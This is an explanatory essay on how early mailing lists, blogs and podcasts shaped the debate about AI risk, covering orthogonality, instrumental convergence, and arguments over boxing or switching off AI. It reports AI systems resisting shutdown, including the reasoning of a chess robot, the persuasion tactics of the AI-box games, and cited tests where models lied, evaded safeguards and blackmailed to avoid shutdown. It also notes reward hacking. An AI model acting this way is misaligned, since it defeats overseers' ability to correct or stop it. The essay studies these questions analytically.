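# How early podcasts, video dialogues, blogs and comment threads shaped the debate about AI risk

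## The early argument for AI risk and where it was debated

Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of writers developed the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They did most of this on mailing lists, blogs and comment threads, and in recorded video calls, radio shows and podcasts, rather than in academic journals. The most prolific of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who in 2000 helped found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also took part, sometimes as allies and sometimes as critics.

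A mailing list and a ten-minute talk put different limits on what people can say and who can answer them. A debate's *format* is who takes part, how long they have, whether they speak or write, whether the audience can reply, and what record remains. Format may have shaped the debate about AI risk by helping some framings spread and letting some objections drop out, or the same arguments might have won the same audience in any format.

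### The argument in five steps

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) traces the worry about AI to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler called for a war on machines before they could replace people. lukeprog is the screen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time. The argument that people debated online has five steps, which different authors supplied over almost half a century.

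1. Machines can exceed human intelligence. In a 1965 paper that Gizmodo quotes in an account of his life, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Yudkowsky later defended the step on physical grounds in Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a written interview on *Scientific American*'s blog network. Signals in human nerve fibres travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, he pointed out, and he saw no reason to think the brain's software is nearer the optimum than its hardware.

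2. Capability and goals can vary independently. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the Singularity Institute's work, argued that human traits, good and bad, depend on machinery that evolution took millions of years to build. Neither spite nor kindness will turn up in a program unless someone puts it there. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could excel at all of that and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

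3. Most goals give reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. The 2001 article imagined an AI in a car factory whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. It would resist a change of that goal to red, because its future self would then paint fewer cars green. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, made the point general with a chess robot. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so a robot that values only chess has a reason to prevent the switching off, and further reasons to copy itself and take resources. Bostrom's name for this was instrumental convergence.

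4. Self-improvement could be fast. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good observed, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and that machine a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute's book-length treatment of 2001 took an extremely rapid rise to be the likeliest course, according to the summary *Creating Friendly AI*.

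5. An AI with slightly wrong goals could therefore be disastrous. Bostrom's example in 2012 was a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits. Once it expects more digits from a world without people, its behaviour changes at once.

Yudkowsky sketched for Horgan the simple mathematics behind the fourth step. Suppose an AI improves itself by an amount δ, which makes it clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ, then k²δ, and so on. The total gain is δ(1 + k + k² + …). If k stays below 1, the sum levels off at δ/(1 − k), so when k is one half, the total is only twice the first gain. If k stays above 1, the gains keep growing until physical limits stop them. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth gain after the first is about 117 times as large as the first. Nobody in 2008 could measure k or knew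 whether it would hold steady over many rounds, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this kind of question.

Two other steps in the argument are weaker than they look. The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, as Bostrom noted, and does not establish how likely a badly aimed superintelligence is. To assess that likelihood, he relied on a separate judgment that a machine with a simple goal such as calculating pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. The third step applies to systems that pursue goals by acting in the world, which is how Omohundro defined intelligence at the start of his talk. A program that only computes an answer and stops falls outside this definition, and some of the best critics later used that limitation in their arguments. Bostrom added that convergent reasons may weaken or change where an agent faces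 rivals of similar power.

The early texts were also more hopeful than a reader in 2026 might expect. The 2001 article estimated that making an AI friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all, as long as somebody tried. It even recommended developing Friendly AI (the early name for an AI whose goals are good for people) before other advanced technologies such as nanotechnology. By the time of the Horgan interview, Yudkowsky was talking about hard work that the key actors might have no immediate incentive to do.

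### Three meanings of "singularity"

Newcomers often encountered these arguments under the name "the Singularity", a loose term for a future break that machine intelligence would cause. In a post on MIRI's blog (MIRI, 2007), Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The first school, *accelerating change*, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the future to change at the pace of the past will underestimate how much it changes. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. The second, the *event horizon*, is the view of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who coined the term. He held that minds smarter than ours would make the future far stranger than most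 science fiction. In the strong form, nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds appear. The third, the *intelligence explosion*, is Good's idea, which Yudkowsky shared. Its strong form is the runaway case in which k stays above 1.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is predicting what Vinge called unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace after much faster minds take over the work, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

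The distinction mattered because Kurzweil was by far the best-known person associated with the word, and he was an optimist. Horgan, a science journalist, interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008 and recalled that "it didn't go well", because he had taken Yudkowsky for a Kurzweil disciple. In the later written interview, Yudkowsky listed their differences. He thought AI was a software problem and that hardware curves could not predict when it would arrive, and he did not expect outcomes to be good by default. He had also stopped using the word. A listener who knew only Kurzweil's views could reject his smooth curves and wrongly believe that this also refuted the risk argument, which does not depend on them.

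MIRI shared responsibility for the confusion with careless journalists. *What is Friendly AI?* appeared on Kurzweil's own website. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the institute founded its annual conference in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The announcement *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* quoted Kurzweil to promote the event. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the institute's case, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that later authors had called Good's explosion "the Singularity", and cited Kurzweil and Vinge. This description conflated ideas that Yudkowsky had distinguished in his post.

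### The venues

Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* supplies many of the dates for the places where people argued about these ideas.

- 1991: the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would lift limits such as ageing and death. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) names Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil among its members, along with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.
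- February 2000: SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a list for the most startling topics, superintelligent AI above all. Its first email went out on 6 February, five months before the Singularity Institute came into being.
- 2005: Bloggingheads.tv, a website for "diavlogs", its word for recorded split-screen conversations between two people. Horgan's 2008 interview with Yudkowsky took place there.
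- 2006: the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The Summit grew into a two-day event with about 25 speakers a year. Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation, announced in December 2012 that it had acquired the conference, while the institute turned towards research.
- November 2006: Overcoming Bias, a group blog on errors of reasoning, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. Many of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of linked posts, first appeared there, and so did his debate with Hanson in late 2008.
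- February and March 2009: LessWrong, a community blog with threaded comments and voting, which Yudkowsky stocked with his old posts.
- From 2006 on: podcasts. *EconTalk*, which the economist Russ Roberts hosts, began that year, and *Rationally Speaking*, with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci and Julia Galef, in 2010.

People moved between these places, sometimes because the previous one hadn't worked for them. *History of Less Wrong* describes how Yudkowsky tried to teach SL4's readers Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. He gave up, went largely quiet on the list to do research, and then returned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required. The blogs were partly a response to the mailing list's shortcomings. Because people chose their formats as well as working within them, it is hard to separate the formats' effects on the debate from the debate's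 effects on the formats.

### How a format could matter, and what else could explain the spread

A venue most plainly influences a debate by determining who can take part. *LIST: Singularitarians*, the 1999 announcement of another email list, offered membership to people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and included a joke that the list would relax its standards for any random millionaire. Conference organizers choose their speakers, and the people running a video site choose two participants at a time, so the audience may never hear excellent objections from critics who weren't invited.

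The venues also differed in how much detail they allowed. Omohundro told his audience in 2008 that he could give only the basic structure of the argument in ten minutes, and he referred them to his paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), for the rest. He covered self-improvement, expected utility theory, self-protection and resources. His chess robot example is easy to remember, but he passed quickly over the exceptions, including three cases in which an agent would want to change its own goals. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the Extropians list that the first version of his text ran to 740 kilobytes, well over 100,000 words.

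Writers can also link to earlier text, which speakers mostly can't do. In his announcement, Yudkowsky asked readers to check an indexed list of frequent questions before sending comments, since he might already have dealt with theirs. He explained in a February 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, that SL4 preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Referring people to earlier text avoids a lot of repetition, but a newcomer with a good objection to the basics may be given something to read instead of a reply.

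A fourth influence is that audiences could reply, and so could point out mistakes that a radio guest might never hear about. In one small case, Muehlhauser wrote in his timeline that the Extropians discussions from before 1998 were private. A week later Wei Dai, a programmer and veteran of the lists, commented that the archive contained messages from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong.

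In 2012, Dai found that the site hosting the old Extropians messages blocked search engines, so none of the messages appeared in Google until he put up a copy. Until then, arguments from the 1990s were public but almost impossible to find by accident. The 2026 interface first covered 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors, and later 256,000 messages spanning 20 years.

None of this proves that format made a difference, because at least four other things could explain why the argument spread. The simplest is that people may have accepted the argument because it is a good one. Muehlhauser's history gives this some support, since writers repeatedly reached parts of the argument long before there were blogs. Good discussed an intelligence explosion in print in 1959, and a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan has a computer worm that seeks resources and fakes its own death. If the argument spread because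 it is good, it should have persuaded people about equally well wherever they heard it in full.

Money may also have shaped the debate. Thiel helped to found the Summits, and in 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. That grant came too late to explain anything before 2014, and in some cases online writing came first and brought in the money. When MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had come across it, four named Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which he had published online in instalments.

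Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) may have done more to raise interest in AI risk than all the forums together. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. But Bostrom had been on the Extropians list, and an early version of Overcoming Bias named him as a contributor, so the book was not wholly independent of the forums. The remaining explanation is AI progress itself. A veteran of the Extropians list said in 2026 that discussing self-improving AI as a hypothetical was different from discussing it with examples in public view. If progress explains most of the interest, people who never read the old debates should have become worried at about the same time as those who did.

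### Sorting the objections, and what the archives leave out

Many of the objections were *lay objections*, meaning that they came from people who did not work on AI risk, even if they were experts in another field. We can sort what happened to these objections using three verdicts, and more than one can apply to the same case.

An objection counts as *answered* here if someone replied directly to its premises at the time, even if the reply has not held up. Horgan said he liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realise that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky replied that an act can be stupid given what an agent wants, but that "stupid" does not apply to the agent's final wants, so a machine that wants only paperclips is making no error. Some philosophers think that certain desires are irrational, but Bostrom argues in his paper that a machine could fail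 their test of rationality and still be very powerful.

An objection was *dismissed* if someone responded with a label, a joke, a charge of bias or a link, without addressing its premises. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky added a mock fourth school, "Apocalyptism", for people who think that "it's geek religion, man". The joke is a fair criticism of lazy readers, but it doesn't settle whether religious hopes and fears were influencing anyone's forecasts. Critics did the same. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, and Yudkowsky rightly complained that nobody can learn what self-improving software will do by psychoanalysing the people who worry about it.

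An objection *anticipated a later concern* if events bore out its point, or if researchers or governments later took it up. Omohundro mentioned in 2008 that some people feared "wireheading", in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success, like a rat pressing a lever wired to its pleasure centre. He answered that designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal as winning chess games in the world rather than raising a counter of games won. The distinction is sound but has proved hard to put into practice. Researchers now study a closely related problem called reward hacking, in which systems exploit flaws in how people score them.

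All three verdicts depend on which records survive. Comment threads show only what people who cared enough to write thought of what they read. People sympathetic to the argument for AI risk also kept most of the transcripts, so they decided what was worth saving. MIRI turned the Hanson–Yudkowsky posts into an ebook, and Muehlhauser collected the old Extropians messages while he ran the institute. Omohundro approved the transcript of his own talk after an editor had revised it for clarity. I know of no reason to suspect bad faith.

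The public archive of the Extropians list lacks roughly the first five years of messages because the early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private. Muehlhauser thought it nearly impossible to get permission from all of them to release the messages. Most of the web links in the surviving messages no longer work, so where someone answered an objection with a link, the answer may be lost.

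## Mailing lists and the objection that a dangerous AI can be boxed or switched off

One of the most common objections to the AI risk argument is that people could keep the machine on an isolated computer and unplug it if it misbehaves. Raising this objection takes no technical knowledge. Yudkowsky recalled in the blog post *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that by 2002 he had heard it so often that he devised a game to deal with it. The game began on small mailing lists, where few newcomers were present to press the objection.

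### Who was on the lists

The Extropians list covered almost everything futuristic, and by 1998 some members who wanted a narrower focus were founding specialist lists. An email headed *Singularity mailing list* pointed readers to one list on how to achieve superintelligence and another on practical ways to survive the Singularity.

Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list followed in April 1999. In *LIST* he passed on three complaints about the Extropians: they talked too little about what to do now, they lacked the resources to do anything, and they wrote too many poor posts. He vetted members instead of moderating messages, and might ask applicants he didn't know to submit a first post in advance. When someone posted an opinion piece, a reader could respond and the author could answer, but then the exchange had to stop. Anyone with more to say could go back to the Extropians list, or wait a week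 and write a counter-article of equal quality. He also ruled out most ethics and philosophy, including whether a given future was desirable.

SL4, which Yudkowsky started the next year, did allow long threads. Its members also held live text chats, and in 2002 Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for lending them the server. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Worley wrote even short answers to common questions for readers familiar with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology. SL4's focus on advanced topics let critics skip the introduction and attack a particular step in an argument. But people who join a list about superintelligence tend to assume that it is coming, and that whoever builds it will treat it as dangerous. A software salesman might have rightly doubted the second assumption.

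### Why a box or a switch might fail

The argument over confinement is older than the SL4 mailing list. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". His argument against it and later ones rest on three premises: the system has goals that stopping it would hinder, it foresees that people may stop it, and it can influence them before they notice.

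Omohundro's chess robot, which can't play once it is off, illustrates the premise about goals. Suppose a machine expects to achieve something worth V to it if it keeps running and nothing if it doesn't, and people will press the switch with probability p. Disabling the switch is then worth pV to the machine, so it has a reason to try whenever pV exceeds what it expects to lose by trying, including through the risk of getting caught. The best objection is that designers can influence V. They could build a program that answers a question and stops (the "tool AI" idea), or one that is indifferent to whether it is on or off, and such a machine gains nothing by resisting. This is a good reply to the claim that every possible AI would fight its off-switch. It gives less support to the claim that people can simply unplug a dangerous AI, because somebody still has to build the indifference in and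 check that it is there.

The premise about foresight can also be challenged on the grounds that a machine can plan around its keepers only if it knows it has them. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this possibility in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, considered him the star of the day. In a "leakproof" singularity, researchers would create AI inside a simulated world and watch it there. They would have to stop information about people from leaking in, as well as stop the AI from getting out. Chalmers conceded that nobody could do this perfectly, since even watching the simulation lets something out, but he still thought early systems would be safer in a virtual world than in a physical body. This is the strongest version of the boxing proposal. The article that grew out of the talk drew 26 contributions to a symposium,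 and Chalmers responded to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. However, developers now train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, so the proposal's main condition, that the AI receive no information about people, is no longer met.

A box might also give early warning if weaker systems made clumsy attempts to escape before stronger systems made competent ones. The standard reason not to rely on this is Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which cooperates for as long as cooperation serves its goal. A machine that includes the risk of getting caught in the calculation above will wait until that risk is low.

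To support the premise about influence, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house, with little data from outside and masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. But more time to think does not give the prisoner more information, and a prisoner who sees very little of the outside could spend centuries refining a wrong guess. The masters can also refuse advice that they cannot check, or require several people to agree before anyone acts on it. Vinge himself doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight.

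On the web page where he set out his game in 2002, Yudkowsky conceded that a box might hold an AI less clever than people. He argued that people could not rely on a box to hold a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than a human, because "humans are not secure". The people he argued with replied that they could always just say no.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky offered to test that reply. He would play an AI in a box, his opponent would play a gatekeeper who alone could release it, and they would type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper $10. Nathan Russell, a computer science student according to The Manitoban's *The Singularity* (2014), played in March 2002 and let him out. David McFadzean played in July, for $20, and also let him out.

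Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a protocol under which the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character, but must keep talking. The AI player may not offer anything of value in the real world, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI go. Neither may reveal anything but the result unless both consent. A single gatekeeper decides, although Yudkowsky listed games with a committee as a variant for others to try. He would play only against people who advocated boxing and who said they couldn't imagine even a transhuman AI persuading them.

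He relaxed that last condition when people began to offer him thousands of dollars. He played three more games, winning the first against Carl Shulman and losing the next two to Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex, which brought his record to three wins in five. He then stopped playing. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote in 2008.

Five games are too few to show whether higher stakes made the gatekeepers harder to persuade. In the first two games, both of which Yudkowsky won, a gatekeeper who gave in passed up $10 or $20. On the terms he quotes for the later games, giving in could cost $5,000. But he won three of the five games, and if those wins had fallen at random, the first two games would both have been wins three times in ten. The later players also differed in attitude, since he thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced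 that no AI could persuade them. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects, set no time limit, and persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in many of the trials but not all.

### What a secret game can prove

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the first two results to the Extropians list on 6 July and drew criticism within a day. Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it would prove, given that the AI player might lie. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and has to announce the release himself, so the AI player can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. He added that people kept telling him nothing could convince them against their will, and that the game was meant to show they were wrong.

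One good counterexample is enough to answer a claim as sweeping as "I can always say no." If an ordinary human being can get a determined gatekeeper to give in, that claim is a poor foundation for safety, even though Yudkowsky lost two later games. But the only evidence outsiders saw was a message in which the gatekeeper said he had given in. *About the AI box experiment*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the game establishes only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post such a message.

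Hal Finney, a programmer and a friendlier reader, found the results fascinating but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been and what they thought would happen if they changed their minds. In his own *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Finney (2002) suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and publish the conversation. This would have removed much of the doubt without revealing what was said during the game. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page, but he mentions no such interviews in his account of the three later games.

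Yudkowsky told another member of the list on 9 July that he kept the conversations secret so that people could not read them and declare that they wouldn't have been convinced. The worry is reasonable, because an argument is easier to resist when reading it afterwards than when facing it in person. But because of the secrecy, sceptics can't check whether the gatekeeper played seriously, and people who want a better box can't learn how this one failed. On his page, Yudkowsky advised those who asked how he had done it to "respect the unknown unknowns".

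The simulation is unrealistic in two opposite ways. A human player is presumably less persuasive than a superhuman AI, but a gatekeeper who knows the danger is imaginary is presumably easier to persuade than one who thinks it is real. Without transcripts, outsiders can't judge which difference matters more. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is a better description than the usual name, "experiment".

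### How the story spread

Secrecy made the games weaker evidence but a better story. Anyone can retell the plot in a minute without knowing about computers, and the part listeners most want to hear is missing. In 2008 Yudkowsky quoted reactions from users of the Something Awful forums, one of whom called him "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to". Twelve years after the first game, the Manitoban ran the story for students in Canada. Byzantine Laser, a player of the science-fiction game *Eclipse Phase*, recommended it on the game's forum in *The AI Box Experiment*.

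Yudkowsky's losses were less widely known than his wins. He never got round to adding the later games to his original page, which still lists two games and two wins, and the *Eclipse Phase* player linked to that page. One reader of the 2008 post had been about to bet $2,000 against Yudkowsky's $100 that he could hold out as gatekeeper. The reader said that until then he had known only of the successes.

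### What developers did instead

Both players in an AI-box game assume that the AI is in a box. Commercial developers had little reason to box an AI, and no AI had to persuade them to let it out, because an assistant that can't reach the outside world can't do much of the work that customers pay for. By 2025, according to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, AI agents were increasingly acting for users through email and coding tools, often with access to large amounts of information on the users' computers.

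Vinge had come closest to foreseeing this. He argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. He was writing about rules built into the machine, but the argument applies equally to confining it. It doesn't depend on a superhuman persuader or a weak-willed gatekeeper, and it would probably have been more useful to a policymaker than the games were.

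The record on off-switches is more mixed. Fortune (2025) described fictional test scenarios in which models from several companies lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal corporate secrets to avoid shutdown. Anthropic, which ran the tests, emphasised that it had deliberately limited the models' choices. The results support the premise that a system can foresee being stopped and act to avoid it, but give little indication of how often this would happen in normal use.

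Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and said that its newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2026 that the company's remedies included training on stories in which AIs behave admirably under stress. If Anthropic's diagnosis is right, the models were imitating familiar stories more than reasoning from their goals as Omohundro's robot does, so the tests support his general argument less than they seem to, though they still show that an AI can resist shutdown.

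Isolation has meanwhile returned as a precaution in testing. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, in connection with the findings in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Vinge, Yudkowsky and Omohundro replied to the objection's premises, and their replies still hold against the claim that a box or a switch would control any AI indefinitely. The more modest proposal, to isolate a system while people are still finding out what it does, anticipated a later concern. Yudkowsky partly conceded this proposal in a line of dialogue before moving on to the transhuman case, and his games led a large audience to think of boxing as naive.

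## Blogs and comment threads: answering an objection with a link

On a mailing list, new messages soon bury an answer, and the next newcomer raises the same objection. A blog post keeps its own address, so a blogger can answer an objection once and link to the answer from then on. Yudkowsky made this his main method, and his readers came to use the hundreds of posts in the Sequences as ready replies to anyone who doubted the AI risk argument.

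### How the stock grew

Yudkowsky posted on Overcoming Bias almost daily and built each post on earlier ones. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, published on 5 September 2007, follows up on his own post from four days earlier and on one by Hanson. Within two days he had linked to it from two new posts. Anyone could comment, and some of the best objections to his views are in the comments.

LessWrong added voting and ran on software like that of the discussion site Reddit. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, and *History of Less Wrong* reports peak traffic of over 15,000 page views a day.

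Readers then began to condense the posts. In *Overcoming Bias Summaries*, Zahra (2009) set out to reduce each one to a single sentence. LessWrong members wrote wiki pages such as *Absurdity heuristic*, which defines the term and lists posts that use it. In 2011 they were rereading the whole series in order, with a short summary of each post.

The summary at the head of *[SEQ RERUN] Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* leaves out some of Yudkowsky's qualifications. He had called the future "usually" absurd and noted that no event of the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy. The summary has "consistently absurd" and omits the remark about physics. The organisers also asked people to comment in the new thread instead of the old one, where readers had already disputed the post.

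### Why Yudkowsky went back to the basics

In 2011 the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog and asked what he was trying to do. Yudkowsky said he still wanted to build a safe self-improving AI, but had spent a few years "beating my head against the wall" trying to get other people involved. He decided his audience lacked the ideas needed to follow the argument. He joked that saving the world through AI research can't compete with a society for treating rare diseases in cute kittens unless people have heard of things like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a million victims than about a thousand.

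He had tried a more academic version of this approach in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He reasoned that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists need it to pursue their goals. Anyone who did destroy it would probably be surprised, which makes errors of judgement worth studying.

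Yudkowsky told Baez that the institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started explaining the basics. That is weak evidence that the posts worked, because the institute also ran its Singularity Summits in those years.

If he could teach only one idea, he said, it would be the difference between rationality and rationalisation. Someone who wants to know which of two boxes holds a diamond weighs the evidence and then writes a conclusion. A salesman hired to sell Box A writes "Box A contains the diamond" at the bottom of the page, then fills in the arguments above it. A stock of ready answers is equally useful to both, and a reader who already believes in AI risk can easily use it as the salesman would.

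Baez also raised objections of his own, and Yudkowsky addressed their substance. Baez expected many readers to want humanity to survive but to recoil from self-improving AI as the means. In part of his reply, Yudkowsky drew a more hopeful conclusion from the point that the car-painting AI would protect its goal. He argued that an AI that starts with good goals should keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

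He then admitted that he couldn't turn this into a proof. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove, for some statement P, that "if this system can prove P, then P is true". By the theorem, it can then prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So an AI that reasons by proof has trouble establishing that a successor with the same rules will be trustworthy.

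Baez also asked how an AI that keeps rewriting itself could avoid spectacular mistakes. Yudkowsky answered directly that it could act cautiously in the outside world and prove each change to its own code correct, much as chip makers sometimes verify a design before it leaves the factory. This answer fits current systems badly because developers train neural networks on data and can't prove much about what the result will do. Baez had thus anticipated a later concern.

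Baez remarked that the interview should really have the shape of a tree, with a branch for every follow-up question, as comment threads do. But he also found it distressing that people with different visions of the future did most of their serious thinking among the like-minded and grew more confident than an outsider would think reasonable, a problem that a thread on one group's blog doesn't solve.

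### "That's absurd!"

In each of three posts, Yudkowsky described an objection he often met as an error and gave the error a name. The post on absurdity addresses the objection "Absurd!", which people make to many predictions about technology. He suggested that people judge an event improbable when it doesn't resemble what they are used to. This usually works, since most objects don't float upwards, but it fails for helium balloons.

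He argued that the habit becomes a bias when someone ignores a known law or good abstract evidence to the contrary. It also fails when surface appearances change quickly, as they do over fifty years of history. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for saying he would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

This is a fair reply to someone who says only "absurd". Yudkowsky's examples of things that sound absurd included an egg unscrambling itself and "Machines thinking", which sounds much less absurd in 2026. But he also claimed that crying "Absurd!" had done worse over the last few centuries than saying "I don't know". A commenter objected that he was looking only at absurd-sounding things that had happened, a highly selected sample, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half were about right.

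Another reader defended Yudkowsky with numbers. A common way to score forecasts is to take the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened and drop the minus sign, so that a lower score is better. If calling a prediction absurd means giving it a 1% chance, and 10% of such predictions come true, the average score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61, or about 0.47. Giving each prediction a 10% chance would have scored 0.33, so the reader was right that calling predictions absurd worsens a forecaster's score. But giving each a 50% chance would have scored 0.69, which is worse than either. On these assumptions, 50% scores better than 1% only if more than about 15% of the "absurd" predictions come true, and nobody in the thread had counted how many did.

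Hanson suggested in the comments that people may distrust long chains of abstract reasoning because such chains are prone to error and overconfidence. Someone who calls a five-step argument absurd may therefore have good grounds to suspect a faulty step, even if they can't find it. Telling them about absurdity bias doesn't show that the steps are sound.

### "You mean like *Terminator*?"

Yudkowsky reported that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response was a reference to *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* explained why he refused to start the discussion from such stories. Writers choose events that make a good story, and Bostrom had pointed out that a film in which humanity suddenly dies out wouldn't be much fun to watch. A story also has to follow one line of events, so it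 can't spread probability over many as a forecaster can.

Yudkowsky argued that a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* is one possibility among perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, and that each bit of evidence halves the number remaining. It would take 98 bits to narrow the possibilities to four and only two more to identify the right one. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all of that narrowing. Yudkowsky admitted making the same mistake himself. During an argument about brain implants, he had indignantly defended a character in a Vinge novel as "crippled" before remembering that the man was fictional.

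This is right as a point about evidence, but it can miss what the other person means. "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" may be a clumsy way of asking who would give an AI control of weapons and why, and that question doesn't depend on the film. The other side's examples can also lead people to treat fiction as evidence. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a vivid story with a single plot, and listeners may remember it as though it had happened.

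Critics outside the group noticed the new rule quickly. In January 2008, *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, a post on a blog hostile to the movement, quoted a reader who said the "latest gambit" of hard-core futurists was to treat science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. That exaggerates, because Yudkowsky objected to treating fiction as evidence and later wrote a good deal of it himself. Although films and novels were never evidence of what future AI would do, they can affect how a real AI behaves if Anthropic is right that stories of evil AI helped teach its models to resist shutdown. Nobody in the thread was discussing that kind of influence.

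### "Come back when you have a PhD"

In December 2008, Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* addressed the complaint that nobody should listen to him because he had no doctorate. He thought people who said this had usually rejected his idea within a moment because it sounded like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had searched for a reason and found the missing PhD only when asked for one. As evidence, he noted that people didn't raise the complaint when he wrote about rationality. He had also never heard that the critics who demanded a doctorate from Drexler changed their minds after Drexler spent six years working out the details of his nanotechnology and earned one.

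This is useful advice for anyone about to spend years meeting a demand that may not be sincere. But Yudkowsky wrote that both sides should ask themselves the question, and that people who psychoanalyse each other in public tend to wreck the conversation. His list of hidden sources of disagreement includes respectable ones, such as uncommon scientific knowledge and professional instincts.

The post is about why people make the objection and barely discusses whether it is valid, which the commenters took up instead. Hanson replied that there need not be one true objection, because an estimate can combine several factors, including whether experts have reviewed the claim. A commenter called poke went further, arguing that scientists ignored ideas like the Singularity because they found nothing in them to work on, and that "you can't prove this isn't possible" is no reason to take up an idea.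 Poke also argued that a doctorate forces people to solve something small before they speculate about something big. The writing on rationality, in poke's view, read like sage advice, and nobody cares whether a television psychologist is a real doctor.

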